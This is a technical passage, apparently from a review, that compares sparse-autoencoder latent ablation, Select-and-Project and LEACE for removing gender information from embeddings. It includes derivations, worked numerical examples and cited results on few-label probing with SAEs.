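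Zero ablation subtracts only the chosen latent's contribution, while projection subtracts everything along the latent's decoder direction, whether it came from that latent, another latent or the reconstruction error. Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and an activation of 2, but the whole activation vector has a component of 3 along that direction. Zero ablation reduces that component to 1, and projection reduces it to 0.

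Projection therefore works better under absorption, as long as the direction represents only the attribute. Removing the "female" direction from an activation for "actress" would leave the part that represents acting. Chanin and colleagues similarly projected the "S" probe's direction out of latent 1085's decoder direction. When they ablated what was left, they found no significant effect on spelling.

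The drawback of projection is that, like LEACE, it applies the same transformation to every biography. If the direction also carries information about occupation, projection removes that information even from biographies on which the latent was never active. Kiepura and colleagues apply LEACE to the embeddings' coordinates along the chosen decoder directions, with orthogonal projection as a control.

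### Projecting off encoder weights

Each SAE latent $i$ also has an encoder weight vector $e_i$ (a row of $W_E$), which determines when the latent activates. The latent's preactivation is $z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a constant. Training does not force $e_i$ to match the latent's decoder direction.

As a result, zero ablation can leave even a chosen latent partly readable. If a ReLU latent is active, its activation equals $z_i$. After subtracting $z_i d_i$ from $x$, the latent's new preactivation is

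$$e_i \cdot (x - z_i d_i) + b_i = z_i (1 - e_i \cdot d_i).$$

If $e_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.7, 30% of the signal remains, and a new linear classifier can use it. Projecting out $e_i$ instead makes $e_i \cdot x'$ zero for every input, so the latent's preactivation is constant.

Bărbălau and colleagues built their method, Select-and-Project (S&P TopK), around the encoder weights. They argue that these act as attribute detectors, much like the weights of a linear classifier. The basic version projects off all the chosen encoder vectors. The full version first combines them into a single axis:

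1. Rank the latents with Stylist, the Wasserstein rule described earlier, and keep the top 16.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from these 16 preactivations, giving a weight $w_i$ for each latent.
3. Add up the encoder vectors using those weights, $v = \sum_{i \in S} w_i e_i = E_S w$, where $E_S$ has the chosen encoder vectors as its columns.
4. Project every embedding off $v$: $\;x' = x - \dfrac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\, v$.

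They call the weighted sum interpolation and intend it to protect the target. In their account, SAEs learn mixtures such as "human and male" and "human and female" rather than pure latents for "male" and "female". Projecting out all of these mixed latents also removes the shared human part, including information about hair. Giving one gender's latents positive weights and the other's negative weights cancels the shared part and leaves the difference between male and female.

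### Select-and-Project on photographs of faces

Bărbălau and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) tested the method on CLIP image embeddings. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on about 37 million images. The attribute was gender, and half the images in each test served as labelled reference data.

CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photographs, also has labels for hair color, which served as the target. The researchers measured bias by retrieving the 500 images that best matched a text query and comparing their gender balance with that of the whole dataset, using KL divergence, which is zero if the two match. They measured damage by the lowest ROC-AUC among the combinations of gender and hair color. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

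| Latents chosen by | Edit | KL divergence (lower is better) | Worst-group ROC-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Stylist | Zero ablation, error restored | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Projection off 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Stylist | Projection off 16 encoder vectors | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | Projection off the single encoder axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |
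| Probe weights | Zero ablation, error restored | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Probe weights | Projection off 16 encoder vectors | 0.056 | 0.632 |
| Probe weights | Projection off the single encoder axis | 0.104 | 0.751 |

Zero ablation works poorly with both ways of choosing latents. With Stylist's latents, it roughly halves the bias but reduces hair-color accuracy in the worst group almost to chance. With latents chosen by probe weights, it reduces that accuracy as much and more than doubles the bias.

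Projecting off all 16 encoder vectors reduces bias the most, by 69%, but lowers the worst-group ROC-AUC from 0.755 to 0.629. Projecting off the single axis instead keeps the score at 0.752 but reduces bias by only 30%, so protecting hair color gives up more than half of the debiasing. These numbers fit the explanation about shared human features, but they also fit a simpler one, that removing one dimension has a smaller effect on both bias and hair color classification than removing 16. Projecting off 16 random directions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

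The abstract reports an improvement over conventional SAE use by a factor of up to 3.2. That figure compares the bias left by the single axis (0.079) with that left by zero ablation of latents chosen by probe weights (0.260), which was worse than no intervention. Zero ablation of Stylist's latents left less bias than the single axis (0.061) but severely degraded hair color. The single axis is useful because it removes some bias with almost no side effects.

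On FairFace, a set of more than 100,000 photographs balanced by demographic group, the queries were stereotypes such as "burglar". KL divergence was 0.130 without an edit. Projection off the encoder vectors reduced it to 0.042 for latents chosen by probe weights and 0.048 for those chosen by Stylist, the reverse of their ranking on CelebA. With probe-weight selection, zero ablation reduced the divergence to 0.057, and projection off the decoder directions reduced it only to 0.105. Encoder projection reduced bias the most on both datasets, while zero ablation and decoder projection gave similar results on CelebA but not on FairFace. FairFace has no suitable target label, so these results don't measure damage. They also appear to come from projecting off all 16 vectors, which leaves CelebA as the only test of the single axis.

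Neither dataset provides a measure of leakage. A new classifier might still recover gender from the edited embeddings even when the search results are balanced.

### The single axis is a linear probe

Despite the SAE, the full version of Select-and-Project is close to ordinary supervised linear projection. The logistic regression in step 2 computes a score from the chosen preactivations $z_S = E_S^\top x + b_S$. Substituting this into the score gives

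$$w \cdot z_S + c = w^\top E_S^\top x + w \cdot b_S + c = (E_S w) \cdot x + \text{constant} = v \cdot x + \text{constant}.$$

The regression is a linear probe for gender on the original embedding, and $v$ is its weight vector. Bărbălau and colleagues also note this in their appendix. The edit uses neither the decoder nor sparsity, because preactivations are linear in $x$. The SAE only restricts $v$ to linear combinations of the 16 chosen encoder vectors. If those vectors spanned the whole embedding space, the method could learn any direction that an ordinary probe can.

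They argue that the restriction prevents the probe from using accidental correlations that the chosen latents do not represent, and that with only 16 weights to learn, the probe should need fewer examples. Results on CelebA give some evidence that the restriction helps. Projecting off the normal of an ordinary probe trained on the same embeddings and labels gave a KL divergence of 0.146, which is worse than no edit, while projecting off the restricted axis gave 0.079. Hair-color performance was almost identical. They did not vary the number of labels, so the claim about needing fewer examples is untested.

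An ordinary probe is also a weak opponent. It can give a large weight to a direction in which women and men barely differ, like that of latent C in the earlier example. Projecting off the probe's normal can then leave most of the difference between the class averages in place. If that difference is $\Delta$, the projection leaves

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \frac{v \cdot \Delta}{v \cdot v}\, v,$$

which is zero only if $v$ and $\Delta$ are parallel. With $\Delta = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, for example, $(0, 4)$ remains. Stylist picks latents whose values differ between women and men, so restricting the axis to those latents may simply pull it closer to $\Delta$. LEACE works from the class averages themselves and removes the whole difference, so it would have been a much more informative comparison.

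Bărbălau and colleagues did not compare their method with LEACE in the main text or the appendix. Their baselines were zero ablation, the ordinary probe, and techniques that edit the text query instead of the image embedding. The best text-editing technique, BendVLM, reached 0.019 on CelebA and used information about the specific search task. Combining it with Select-and-Project lowered this to 0.010, so the two edits complement each other, but BendVLM and LEACE might do so too.

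## How LEACE uses the same labels

LEACE computes its edit from two quantities, and only the first requires labels. The first is the gap between the class averages, $\Delta = \bar{x}_{pos} - \bar{x}_{neg}$, which for gender is the average activation for women minus the average for men. The second is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate of the activations varies and how the coordinates vary together.

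### Why equal averages stop a linear classifier

Belrose and colleagues prove their theorem for every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as logistic loss or squared error. Under any such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

Equal averages are enough because of Jensen's inequality. Since the loss is convex, replacing each woman's activation with the average for women, and each man's with the average for men, cannot raise any linear classifier's expected loss. If the two averages are equal, the classifier then gives everyone the same output, so with the original activations it did no better than a constant guess.

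Conversely, suppose the averages differ and the loss is logistic. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability $p$, the share of women in the data. A linear classifier makes this guess when all its weights are zero, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is then $-p(1-p)\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ is not zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of $\Delta$ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

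The classes have the same average activation exactly when the label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation. Both conditions are equivalent to every linear score of the activation having the same average in each class, including the score of an occupation classifier already in use and the scores of classifiers nobody has trained yet.

The theorem is about loss, so accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose a quarter of women have the value 3 and the rest −1, while a quarter of men have the value −3 and the rest 1. Both groups average zero, yet guessing "woman" for every negative value and "man" for every positive one is right 75% of the time. A direct search for the most accurate cutoff would find this rule, but training a probe with logistic loss would not, because the best such probe gives everyone the same score.

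### The smallest edit that closes the gap

An affine edit $x' = Mx + b$ changes the gap from $\Delta$ to $M\Delta$, because the constant $b$ cancels, so it linearly erases the attribute exactly when $M\Delta = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which also erases everything else, and the orthogonal projection that removes the direction of $\Delta$, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls Mean Projection.

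Among all affine edits that satisfy the condition, LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared distance between $x'$ and $x$. Belrose and colleagues derive it for any number of classes:

$$x' = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the whitening matrix. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the labels. If some directions have no variance, $W$ uses a pseudoinverse instead of the inverse.

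The formula has three steps:

1. Whiten the centered activations, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. In the whitened space, find the part of the activation that lies along the gap between the classes.
3. Convert that part back to the original coordinates and subtract it from the activation.

LEACE whitens the activations before projecting, which makes perpendicular directions uncorrelated, so the projection removes only what covaries with the label. Without whitening, two perpendicular directions can still be strongly correlated, and deleting one discards information about the other.

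With two classes, the whitened gap is the single vector $W\Delta$, and $\Pi$ projects onto it. Substituting this and using $W^2 = \Sigma^{-1}$ gives

$$x' = x - \Delta\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}.$$

The fraction is a single number for each biography. Up to scale, it is a linear regression's prediction of gender from the activation. It averages $1-p$ over women and $-p$ over men, a difference of 1, so subtracting $\Delta$ times the fraction closes a gap of exactly $\Delta$.

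The LEACE edit has the same form as deleting one SAE latent. The latent's encoder vector would be $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta / (\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta)$, and its decoder direction would be $\Delta$. Unlike a real latent, it has no threshold, so it is active on every biography and can be negative. Its encoder and decoder vectors also have a dot product of exactly 1, so deleting it removes all of the signal that its encoder vector reads.

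The formula needs labels only to estimate $\Delta$, so a user can estimate $\Sigma$ from many unlabelled biographies. If another positive definite matrix replaces $\Sigma$, the edit still satisfies $M\Delta = 0$ and linearly erases the attribute on the labelled sample, but it moves the activations further than necessary. Using the identity matrix gives Mean Projection. If even unlabelled data are scarce, shrinking the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix makes whitening more stable. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) does this in a related method.

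Earlier linear methods had to search for the directions to remove. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which trains a classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the directions given by its weights, and repeats. On word embeddings, INLP took 35 rounds to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction from 100% to 49.3%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which trains a projection of limited rank against a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the projected representations.

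### A worked example in two dimensions

Let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ on average only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates are correlated. For a centered point $(x_1, x_2)$, the numerator of the fraction is $x_1 - x_2$ and the denominator is 1. LEACE therefore gives

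$$(x_1, x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)(1, 0) = (x_2, x_2).$$

The mean squared displacement is the variance of $x_1 - x_2$, which is $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. Orthogonal projection off $\Delta$ gives $(0, x_2)$ instead, and its mean squared displacement is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

Four equally common points, taken from an example by Belrose and colleagues with the coordinates swapped, produce this covariance. The second coordinate is 1 or −1 regardless of gender. The first is the second plus 1 for women and the second minus 1 for men. The gap $\Delta$ is then $(2, 0)$, but doubling $\Delta$ leaves the formula unchanged.

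| Person | Original point | After LEACE | Squared distance | After orthogonal projection | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Woman | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Man | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Man | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |

After either edit, each woman is at the same point as a man, so no classifier, even a nonlinear one, can tell them apart. The first coordinate originally contained both gender and a copy of the second coordinate. Orthogonal projection deletes both, but LEACE restores the copy from the second coordinate.

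Suppose the second coordinate measures how much a biography mentions hospitals, and an existing occupation classifier reads only the first coordinate. After LEACE, the classifier still receives the hospital information without gender, whereas after orthogonal projection it receives a constant zero. A classifier retrained after either edit could read the second coordinate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* cites a general result that projections removing the same direction lead to identical predictions once an unregularized linear model has been fully retrained. LEACE's smaller displacement is therefore most useful when a classifier stays fixed or when a search tool compares activations by distance.

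LEACE can do much less damage to a fixed model than SAL, a method based on orthogonal projection. Belrose and colleagues used each method to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Loss rose less with LEACE in all seven models, and removing a random subspace of the same size had little or no effect.

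However, LEACE's edit can lengthen an activation. In the table, for example, it changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection where necessary. Any mixture still erases the attribute, because both matrices map $\Delta$ to zero.

### What the theorem requires of deleted latents

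The theorem applies to edited activations however someone produced them, so it also provides a test for zero ablation. Write $\delta_i$ for latent $i$'s difference in mean activation. With the reconstruction error restored, the gap that remains after deleting the latents in $S$ is

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i d_i.$$

Zero ablation therefore erases the attribute linearly if and only if

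$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i d_i = \Delta.$$

The chosen latents' mean differences, each multiplied by that latent's decoder direction, must add up to the whole gap. If the edit also drops the reconstruction error, the same sum over the remaining latents must be zero instead.

This is one equation for each dimension of the activation, so there are 384 in the main embedding model that Kiepura and colleagues used. LEACE satisfies them all because it removes $\Delta$ itself. Supervised selection can only keep or delete each latent, and its scoring rules rank latents without computing the sum of their contributions.

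The attribution score comes closest to such a check. Taking the dot product of both sides with the gender probe's weights $P$ gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} (d_i \cdot P)\,\delta_i = P \cdot \Delta.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the chosen latents' attribution scores. If this sum equals the probe's whole gap, the condition holds along the probe's direction. It may still fail in every other direction, and a new classifier could then use those directions to predict gender.

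Top-$N$ selection also leaves out many latents with small differences. If 1,000 unchosen latents each contribute a vector of length 0.02, their sum has a length of about 0.6 when the directions are random and 20 when they are all the same. The contributions of related latents, such as those produced by feature splitting, are likely to be partly aligned. Any gap in the reconstruction error is added to this sum.

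Even an SAE with a single, perfect gender latent would usually fail the test. More women than men are nurses, so latents for hospitals and patients also have different averages for women and men. These differences are part of $\Delta$, so making the averages equal requires removing them too. LEACE does this even when it also removes information about the target.

An edit that removes most of the gap between the class means can still leave a lot of leakage, because a linear classifier depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread within each class. Suppose the gap is $(3, 0.3)$ and, within each class, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. With equal numbers of women and men, the best linear classifier is right 94.3% of the time. Erasing the first coordinate shortens the gap by 90% but only lowers accuracy to 93.3%, because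 most of the usable information is in the second coordinate, where the gap is three times the standard deviation. A ranking by mean difference puts the first coordinate far above the second, whereas LEACE uses the full covariance to weigh the directions.

Projecting off the chosen decoder directions only requires $\Delta$ to lie in their span, so the amounts no longer have to match. But the span of 20 or 32 directions is still unlikely to contain a particular vector in hundreds of dimensions. When Kiepura and colleagues projected off 32 decoder directions, linear leakage hardly changed.

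Someone who deletes latents can still get LEACE's guarantee by fitting LEACE to the edited activations with the same labels and applying it, which removes any linear information about the attribute that the deletion left. Deleting the latents would then be worthwhile only if it had some other benefit, such as reducing nonlinear leakage.

### Limits of the guarantee

For an attribute with $C$ classes, LEACE removes at most $C-1$ dimensions, because the class averages, measured from the overall average, have a weighted sum of zero and so span at most $C-1$ directions. That is one dimension for a binary attribute and two for three languages. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Removing few dimensions helps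 preserve the target, but it leaves in place any trace of the attribute in the other dimensions that does not affect the class averages.

The exact guarantee holds only for the activations used to fit the edit. On these, Kiepura and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the covariance between embeddings and labels to a few millionths of its original size, and that higher numerical precision reduced it further. New documents have slightly different averages, so the edit is only approximate for them, and the error is larger when the labelled sample is small.

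The guarantee also no longer holds if the model changes after the fit. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, point out that an encoder in training can move private information into directions that a fixed projection does not remove, so they refit LEACE every five epochs. Belrose and colleagues face a similar problem when editing several layers, because editing one layer changes the activations in the next. They fit LEACE to each layer in order, using activations that already include the earlier edits.

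LEACE doesn't use the target labels, so the smallest displacement doesn't necessarily do the least damage to the target. In Eid and colleagues' experiments on face photographs, a LEACE projection added after training reduced a linear probe's accuracy on sex to 50.2%. But accuracy at recognizing smiles was only 60.7%, compared with 86.3% when they refitted the projection during training. This loss is much larger than the two-point loss on profession in BERT, so the loss in target accuracy has to be measured for each model and task.

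Finally, two distributions with equal averages can still differ in shape. LEACE would not change a coordinate that, like the earlier latent, is 1 for men and 0 or 2 for women, although a small neural network could identify everyone's gender from it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found such leakage with INLP. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier could no longer recover gender, but a network with one hidden layer still did so 85.0% of the time.

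*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to remove both linear and nonlinear information about the attribute in two stages. The first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE, and the second learns a further projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar. The first stage is needed because the second alone does not enforce equal class averages and may leave information that a linear classifier could use. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated, because in the worst case an activation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

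## What either method can learn from a few labels

In theory, supervised selection can have a large advantage over LEACE when labels are scarce, because picking latents from a list takes fewer examples than estimating a direction. Most published tests with few labels find no such advantage for SAEs, but they test how well a method detects an attribute rather than how well it removes one.

### Picking latents from a list and estimating a direction

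Suppose each class has $n$ labelled examples and every latent has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The difference between a latent's two class averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Among $m$ latents unrelated to gender, luck alone makes the largest difference about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard errors. A latent with a true gap of $g$ stands out from these if

$$g > \sqrt{2\ln m}\,\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{4\ln m}{g^2}.$$

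The number of labels needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. Going from 16,384 latents to a million raises the largest difference that typically arises by chance from about 4.1 standard errors to 5.0, which about 50% more labels can offset.

LEACE has to estimate every coordinate of the gap $\Delta$. Each estimate has an error variance of $2/n$, so over $d$ coordinates the errors have a total squared length of about $2d/n$. The cosine between the estimated gap and the true one is then roughly

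$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + 2d/n}}.$$

To hold this cosine steady, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $d$.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) reports a similar contrast for classifiers. The models were trained on 1,000 samples with 50 inputs each, and only five of the inputs affected the label. Ordinary logistic regression had a higher validation error than a model that favors sparse weights. Ordinary logistic regression is rotation invariant, so its predictions don't depend on the axes used to describe the data. LEACE's edit doesn't depend on the coordinates either, so LEACE cannot benefit if gender lies along a few of an SAE's directions.

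The argument for the SAE assumes three things. First, a few latents carry nearly all of the attribute, because each one has to be found separately. Second, these latents are active often enough to show up in a small sample. Third, the correlations among latents are weak. Otherwise, a chance imbalance in the sample can make whole groups of latents look related to the attribute. For example, if the labelled women happen to include more nurses than the labelled men, every latent for hospitals and patients looks gendered.

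### Twenty labels per class

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise within each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the true gap between the class means has length 3. The best linear classifier then gets 93% of people right.

With 20 women and 20 men, the error in the estimated gap has a length of about 15, five times the length of the true gap, and the estimate's cosine with the true gap is only 0.19. Because the noise is equal in all directions, LEACE approximately projects out the estimated gap, which shortens the true gap only from 3 to 2.94. With 2,000 labels per class, the cosine rises to 0.89.

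With 20 labels per class, the difference between a latent's class means has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations. Among 16,384 latents, the largest difference due to chance is about 4 standard errors, so a relevant latent needs a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations to match it.

| Labels per class | Cosine of estimated and true gap | Gap left after projection | Gap a latent needs to stand out | Latents that could share the gap equally |
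|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 2.94 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 2.54 | 0.41 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 0.13 | 500 |

The last column assumes that the relevant latents have perpendicular encoder directions. If five of them share a gap of 3 equally, each has a gap of 3/√5 ≈ 1.3, which is just detectable with 20 labels per class.

The same 40 labels can be enough to pick a direction from a list even when they are nearly useless for estimating one. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gap, and the best of 16,384 random directions reaches only about 0.09. Erasing an estimated direction with a cosine of 0.19 removes almost none of the gap, but that estimate is still much closer to the right latent than to any of the wrong ones.

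Fitting LEACE only within the span of 20 chosen decoder directions could combine the two methods. If those directions are perpendicular and their span contains the whole gap, the noise that matters has 20 dimensions instead of 2,304, and the cosine with 20 labels per class is 0.90. This is the best case for using an SAE. Even if both assumptions hold, 0.90 is somewhat optimistic, because choosing the directions with the same labels exaggerates the gap along them.

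Rare latents are hard to identify from small samples. In the earlier example, latent B was active on 60% of women and 10% of men, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. With 20 labels per class, at least one irrelevant latent would show a larger gap than B by chance more often than not. Latent A was active on 10% of women and no men, a gap of about 0.5, and there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 women would activate it. Choosing the top 20 latents lowers the gap needed for selection to about 1.0, which B would usually reach. But if only a few latents are relevant, most of the others selected would be irrelevant ones with large gaps by chance, and zeroing them may damage the target.

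Gender probably occupies more than five latents in a real SAE. SCR scores for Gemma 2 2B peaked when Chanin deleted 50 or 100 latents. If 50 latents shared the gap equally, finding them would take about 200 labels per class, and with that many labels LEACE's estimate has a cosine of 0.53. The SAE would still have an advantage, but a smaller one than in its best case.

LEACE's error can matter even with thousands of labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates the squared length of the remaining gap as $(d-1)/(n_{tot}\,p(1-p))$, where $n_{tot}$ is the number of labelled examples and $p$ is the share in one class. For 4,000 balanced labels and 2,304 dimensions, this gives 2.3, compared with 1.8 from the calculation above. The approximation holds only when the original gap is large compared with the noise. For 40 labels it gives 230, although the original gap's squared length was only 9.

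The gap of 1.35 that remains with 2,000 labels per class would let a linear classifier identify gender 75% of the time if it used the exact direction of that gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that its own estimate likewise overstates what an attacker who has to learn the direction from data can achieve. An attacker with few labels would do much worse, but one with far more labels than the person who fitted LEACE could come close.

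### Using unlabelled data without an SAE

Because LEACE needs labels only for $\Delta$, anyone with enough unlabelled text to train an SAE has more than enough to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Estimating $\Sigma$ from just the 40 labelled biographies would work badly. With 40 points in 2,304 dimensions, a linear regression can reproduce every gender label exactly, so LEACE would subtract half the estimated gap from each labelled woman's representation and add half to each labelled man's. On those 40 biographies, this is the same as Oracle LEACE, which an appendix to *LEACE* derives for when every example's label is known. The erasure looks perfect on the fitted biographies, but on a new one it depends on the regression's prediction of the person's gender, which will often be poor.

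A good estimate of $\Sigma$ prevents this overfitting but doesn't make $\Delta$ less noisy. After whitening, the noise is again equal in all 2,304 directions. To reduce this noise, the user needs a reason to expect the gap in certain directions and not in others.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most. The user can compute these directions from unlabelled data and estimate the gap only along the first 50. If the whole gap lies within them, 20 labels per class raise the cosine between the estimated and true gaps to 0.80, compared with 0.19 without PCA. If they contain 80% of the gap's squared length, the cosine is 0.69. Shrinkage scales down the parts of the estimated gap that are most likely to be noise, rather than removing them. The user still has to decide which parts to trust, because shrinking every part by the same factor would leave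 the direction unchanged. Both approaches fail if the attribute lies mainly in directions of low variance.

Neither version satisfies LEACE's exact guarantee on the 40 labelled examples, because the edit removes a filtered estimate of the gap. This matters little with so few labels.

Another option is to cluster the document embeddings and give LEACE the cluster numbers as labels. Kiepura and colleagues did this on two trilingual Swiss corpora, and it worked as well as using the true language labels because the clusters matched the languages. A user with a few labels could check which clusters match the attribute, which takes far fewer examples than estimating a direction.

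An SAE is therefore one of several ways to use unlabelled data to learn more from a few labels. In an online discussion of negative results for SAEs, Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, agreed with a commenter who described SAEs as a general unsupervised technique comparable to clustering, rather than one that will discover a model's "true representational directions". To justify using an SAE with a small labelled sample, one would have to show that its directions suit the attribute better than principal components or clusters do.

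### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether SAE latents help when labels are scarce. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a historical figure was male. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and trained probes on the activation at the last token.

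Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes. The latents came from published SAEs of three sizes: 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The other methods used the original activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method was tried with ten hyperparameter settings. The score was ROC-AUC on at least 100 test examples, and 1,945 on average.

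Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether practitioners would benefit from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from those methods plus the SAE probes, and compared the test scores of the two selections. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set. Validation scores are misleading when labels are noisy or the data is shifted, so in those cases they instead compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

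| Setting | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Selected on 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce labels | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful average improvement at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful average improvement |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | Worse on average than logistic regression |
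| Changed test data | 8 datasets, each with 300 altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

The scarce-label result matters most here because the logarithmic argument predicts the biggest benefit from SAE probes when there are very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit on average, even though they broke ties in favor of the SAE probes. Most methods got perfect validation scores at the smallest sizes, so the comparison there was mostly between an SAE probe and the best ordinary method. They also found no average benefit with Llama 3.1 8B for scarce labels, imbalance and label noise.

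In one of the tests with changed data, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't activate on the French phrase. A gender latent chosen from English biographies could similarly fail on biographies in another language.

SAE latents did better on one dataset with realistic labelling errors, a grammar dataset in which many ungrammatical sentences are labelled as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those examples, a classifier using a single latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, though the two methods were about equal across all examples. Human labelling errors often follow a pattern, unlike the random flips in the main test, and a classifier that can use only one latent is less able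 to learn that pattern.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the same maximum on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat a last-token probe 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. The SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, so much of the apparent benefit came from using more of the text.

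The measurements are fairly dependable. Chanin found that a benchmark built from these 113 datasets was the most reliable SAE test in the audit. Repeating it with different random seeds changed its scores by about 0.2%, compared with 4.4% for SCR with ten latents deleted.

### Later tests with few labels

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, report better results for SAEs. Working at OpenAI, they used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, varying the number of positive training examples. Probes on 1,000 latents, again using each latent's maximum over the text, generally beat a probe on the last token's activation.

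For film reviews, however, the SAE probes did worse when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to pooling over tokens, since SAE probes that used only the last token did better than the pooled ones. They didn't include a probe that learns which tokens matter. In Kantamneni and colleagues' test, that baseline removed more than half of the SAE's wins. Tillman and Mossing's most data-efficient method used no SAE. It added a question about the attribute to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a probe on the resulting activation. Adding a question might also help with erasure, but it changes the activation, so an edit fitted to it wouldn't directly apply to an existing classifier.

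In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They sorted scientific papers into eight fields using 1 to 256 labels per class, with five random samples at each size. An SAE trained to predict the neighboring passage did best overall. This suggests that how an SAE is trained affects how much it helps with few labels, but the study compared SAEs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats the original activations.

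*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that outperformed earlier SAEs on the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

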